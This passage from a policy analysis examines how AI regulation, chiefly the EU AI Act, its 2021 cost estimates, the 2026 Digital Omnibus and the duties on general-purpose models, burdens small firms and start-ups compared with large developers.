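Customers could still put pressure on firms that the law does not cover. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, multinational companies often apply EU-level data protection worldwide because a single standard is simpler. For the same reason, a bank might ask every AI supplier for a safety framework, test results and an audit report, even if the law requires these only from the largest developers.

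Suppose a start-up with $2 million in revenue has 40 business customers, each with its own questionnaire. If each questionnaire takes 15 hours to answer and staff time costs $100 an hour, answering them all costs $60,000, or 3% of revenue. If the customers all accepted one standard form that took 60 hours, the cost would fall to $6,000. Amazon has asked the EU to simplify checks on small companies under GDPR. It has an interest in the result because it sells cloud services to many such companies. Still, the idea is sensible and would work for AI too.

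This pressure should be weaker under the frontier AI bills than under GDPR. Websites that dropped small vendors had to obey GDPR themselves and could be fined for sharing data improperly. The frontier AI bills impose duties on developers, so a hospital that bought a small, unaudited model would not violate them. The pressure could become much stronger if insurers, banking regulators or government purchasers required audits.

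It would affect some start-ups more than others. A start-up that builds its product on a large developer's model could show customers that developer's audit. One that trains its own small model would have no audit to show, even though its model is probably less dangerous. Start-ups might then rent models from the largest developers mainly to satisfy customers, and a size exemption would not prevent that.

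Large developers could also pass some duties on to start-ups through contracts. To follow its own safety framework, a developer might require the start-ups that rent its model to keep records of how people use it or to check who their customers are. A start-up could refuse only if it had another good supplier.

Compliance can create business for new firms too. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) studied companies that sell websites tools for requesting visitors' consent. Fewer than 20 were active before GDPR, and one of them, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the market. Newer competitors such as Cookiebot and OneTrust quickly reduced its lead. AI testing companies could similarly benefit from new rules, and cheap standard tools would make it easier for other start-ups to answer their customers' questions.

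Investors might avoid an exempt start-up if they expected it to grow past a threshold. The fall in investment in new European ventures makes this plausible, but GDPR applied to even the smallest of those ventures. Investors have little reason to worry about frontier rules when they fund a company that adapts existing models for dentists, but more reason when they fund a laboratory that hopes to train a frontier model in three years.

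Researchers could measure customer pressure with a method like the one Johnson and colleagues used for websites. They would find businesses that bought AI services from both a covered and an exempt developer before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and see which supplier each business kept if it later dropped one. Similar businesses in places without such a law would provide the comparison group that the website study lacked. The researchers would need to follow the businesses for at least two years, because most of the change in the first week could disappear, as it did after GDPR.

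## The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its two sets of duties affect small firms very differently. The first covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets into a school, and applies to sellers of every size. The second covers developers of general-purpose models, and its heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A start-up can easily sell a high-risk product without training a large model. The best-known estimates of the Act's cost to small firms cover the high-risk duties.

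### The 2021 estimate

Before proposing the law, the European Commission had the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimate the cost of compliance. Their report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), used an AI system worth €170,000 as its standard case. Meeting five requirements, from keeping records to testing for accuracy, would cost €29,277 a year for that system, or 17% of its value. Certification by an outside body would add as much as €23,000.

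The study valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at its workshop thought was too low for AI specialists. Doubling staff pay would raise the yearly cost to about €53,000, or 31% of the system's value. But companies already do some of the required work, and when the study allowed for this, the extra cost in 2025 fell to 11%.

A quality management system costs much more. It consists of the procedures, training and records a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. A company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and have one product assessed, then €71,400 a year, mostly to employ someone to oversee the system.

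These figures come from one expert at Philips, who based them on the rules for medical devices. Of the 11 workshop participants who responded, six thought his estimates the most realistic. To estimate costs for smaller firms, the researchers assumed that about half of the set-up cost is fixed, the other half depends on the number of staff, and the yearly cost is entirely fixed. The last row of the table applies their formula to a firm of ten.

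| Employees | Cost in the first year | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €264,400 to €401,450 | €2,600 to €4,000 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |

In the table, the cost per employee rises steeply as firms get smaller, as the start-up objection predicts. But the researchers built that result into their formula, so the table is not independent evidence for the objection.

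The estimate also assumes that an outside body audits the company, which the Act often doesn't require. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), such bodies currently assess only one type of stand-alone high-risk system, biometric systems. Without the outside audits and reviews, the first-year cost for the firm with 100 employees falls to between €187,000 and €287,000, which is still a lot for a small company.

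### How €400,000 became the price for a small firm

Mueller drew on the study's figures for the headline claims in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* calls "a high-profile US lobbyist". Mueller wrote that a business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. That cost is 4% of turnover, and the 40% figure assumes a profit margin of 10%.

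In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected to both of Mueller's numbers. It was right to object to the €31 billion, which applied the 17% cost to all spending on AI, although the study expected only about 10% of AI systems to be high-risk. Mueller put the cost in 2025 at €10.9 billion, while the study's higher estimate, including certification, was about €1.5 billion. But the 10% was also an assumption. If a quarter of systems turned out to be high-risk, the €1.5 billion would become €3.6 billion.

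CEPS was less convincing about the €400,000 figure. It suggested that Mueller had simply added the highest set-up cost to the yearly cost, but its own study had done the same and reported a first-year total of up to €401,450. The figure is a fair upper limit for a firm of 100 people that starts without a quality system, but it is misleading as a typical cost because many firms already have such a system and a firm can use the same one for a second product.

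The Commission's impact assessment left this cost out. Its staff said that most companies making AI already had quality systems and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). But according to the study the Commission had paid for, small firms were less likely to have them. The assessment therefore omitted a cost that mattered most to small firms. The Commission's critic, however, presented the upper limit of that cost as what a typical small firm could face.

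### Newer figures and an older case

The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no company has yet borne their full cost. Researchers can ask firms what they have spent on preparation, but they cannot yet measure how the duties affect prices, market entry or business survival.

Later estimates often rely on the 2021 study. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The AI Act* describes research by Intellera Consulting, which used a panel of small AI providers and four scenarios to get a more realistic figure. One scenario adapts the 2021 study's standard cost model. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, published an opinion piece, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Its headline gives the same total as Mueller's press release from five years earlier. The two figures may not share a source, but the possibility is worth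 checking.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) forecasts that the Commission's digital simplification package will save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites this figure as evidence that AI rules weigh heavily on start-ups, though the package also covers other digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". It also warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology giants in markets they already dominate, whereas the usual argument is that looser rules help start-ups.

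In *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, Wu and Liu (2023) report actual spending by PerceptIn, a small self-driving vehicle start-up they ran, as an example of what they call a "compliance trap" for AI start-ups. They report that each deployment cost an average of $344,000 in compliance and $150,000 in research and development. In one European city, the company budgeted 20 working days for answering officials' questions about risk but needed 400, which raised the cost from $10,000 to $200,000.

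None of this spending was due to the AI Act, which was not yet law. The spending included a $500,000 campaign in Japan, partly marketing, to win the government's confidence. The figures also cover only one company, PerceptIn, and were calculated by its own chief executive and chief operating officer. Still, the case shows how expensive unclear requirements can be. Wu and Liu blame the lack of standard rules and want an agency modeled on the FDA, so their paper only weakly supports having no regulation.

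### Relief for small firms

The Act lets small firms use simplified technical documents, pay lower assessment fees and test products in free "regulatory sandboxes" under an official's supervision, according to PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech*. An expert quoted there warns that the core requirements still apply to everyone.

Fines are lower too. For most violations of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000, compared with €20 million under GDPR. This should reduce the fear that leads cautious small firms to overspend on lawyers.

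The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. At the 2021 study's yearly rate of €71,400, a 16-month delay saves a firm about €95,000.

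The Omnibus also lets every small and medium-sized enterprise, generally a firm with fewer than 250 employees, use a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to firms with fewer than ten employees. This may be the most valuable permanent change, because it reduces the largest cost in the 2021 estimate. If the simplified system cost half as much to set up and oversee, a firm with 50 employees would save €61,000 to €91,000 in the first year. The actual saving will depend on how much the Commission lets firms leave out.

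Some of the relief now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-firm category. The Omnibus takes its definition from a Commission recommendation, which sets the limit at 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Members of the European Parliament working on similar relief in other laws wanted a limit of 1,000 employees to avoid a sudden jump in duties when a company grows, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies* (2026). The Omnibus removes only part of that jump, because only small and medium-sized firms can use the simplified quality system.

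Another provision could help established companies. If a firm has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A competitor that launches a similar product after the deadline has to comply in full. The advantage may be brief because software changes often, but it could matter in slow-moving markets such as medical equipment. A time limit on the exception would make it fairer.

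### Whether evidence or lobbying moved legislators

The Omnibus justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies that companies would have to deal with. Outsiders can verify this, and it is a good argument for waiting, because a small firm that guesses what a missing standard will require may have to redo the work.

There is much less evidence on costs. The law's preamble says that the burden was "heavier than expected" and refers to consultations with stakeholders. It also mentions data showing that the duty to train staff in AI burdened smaller firms, but it gives no figures for either claim. Legislators softened that duty, so companies must now support their employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

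Lobbyists had asked for much of this. In EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025), the small-business association SMEunited backed the delay. ACT, which represents app developers, says in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) that it had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies and that the new law addresses several of its members' concerns.

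But the industry did not get all the relief that Bonefeld-Dahl wanted for makers of machinery and medical devices. The Omnibus moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to its own sector's safety law, which must adopt equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Medical devices stayed in the main regime, though exemptions are possible where their existing rules protect people equally well. The most likely explanation for the Omnibus is that missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, and that lobbying influenced which firms got extra relief.

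### Duties on model developers

The 2021 study does not help estimate the cost of testing frontier models, because the Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules later, and they have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that do not release their models openly must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models.

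The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer can dispute this. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model, so the Act is closer to California's approach than to Gottheimer's.

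A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $6 million to $11 million at the prices used earlier for American runs. If testing and reporting cost $1 million a year, they would equal 9% to 16% of that, compared with about 1% to 2% for a run ten times as large. If computing prices keep falling by 30% a year, the smaller run would cost roughly $500,000 to $900,000 in 2033. The European threshold is therefore much more likely than the American one to cover small developers, unless the Commission uses its power to raise it.

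Start-ups that adapt other companies' models have more protection. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company generally counts as the developer of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Congress could borrow this rule to fix the unclear definition in the FRONTIER Act.

### The code of practice and who signed it

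In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can meet these duties. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all general-purpose models, and a third, on safety and security, is only for those with systemic risk. A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance, while one that refuses has to show compliance another way. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", since signing one does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

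OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The French developer Mistral signed the whole code, as did smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha in Germany. These choices don't fit neatly with the theory that large firms welcome rules and challengers resist them.

Mistral's reasons for signing the code are especially hard to determine. In the same month, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Mistral may have found the code manageable but the rest of the law too uncertain, or it may have signed because customers and regulators expected it to. Neither the signature nor the letter shows how much the rules burden the company. To measure this, researchers would need its spending on documentation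 and testing, and evidence of whether it delayed a model or trained a smaller one because of them.

The Commission could not enforce the model rules until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and require changes, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the Act's 2024 text, the lower cap for small firms does not cover these fines, so a small model developer could in theory face the full €15 million.

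The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. A start-up that builds a similar product on someone else's model generally answers to national authorities. Google would therefore have one supervisor for its own chatbot, while its small competitors could face authorities that differ in strictness, as they do under GDPR.

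### The small firms with the largest bills

By the 2021 estimate, the high-risk duties would cost a 50-person company that sells software for screening job applicants €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, before any savings from the Omnibus or from avoiding outside audits. The company has no reason to train a model anywhere near 10^25 operations, so it would never have to do frontier testing. It would also have no duties under California's SB 53 and almost certainly none under the FRONTIER Act.

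A critic who uses the €400,000 figure against an American frontier bill is therefore citing the cost of a duty the bill does not contain. The figure is more relevant to state rules on AI in hiring or lending, which reach ordinary software companies. It is still an estimate, and researchers will have little chance to compare it with firms' actual spending until the European duties begin in December 2027.
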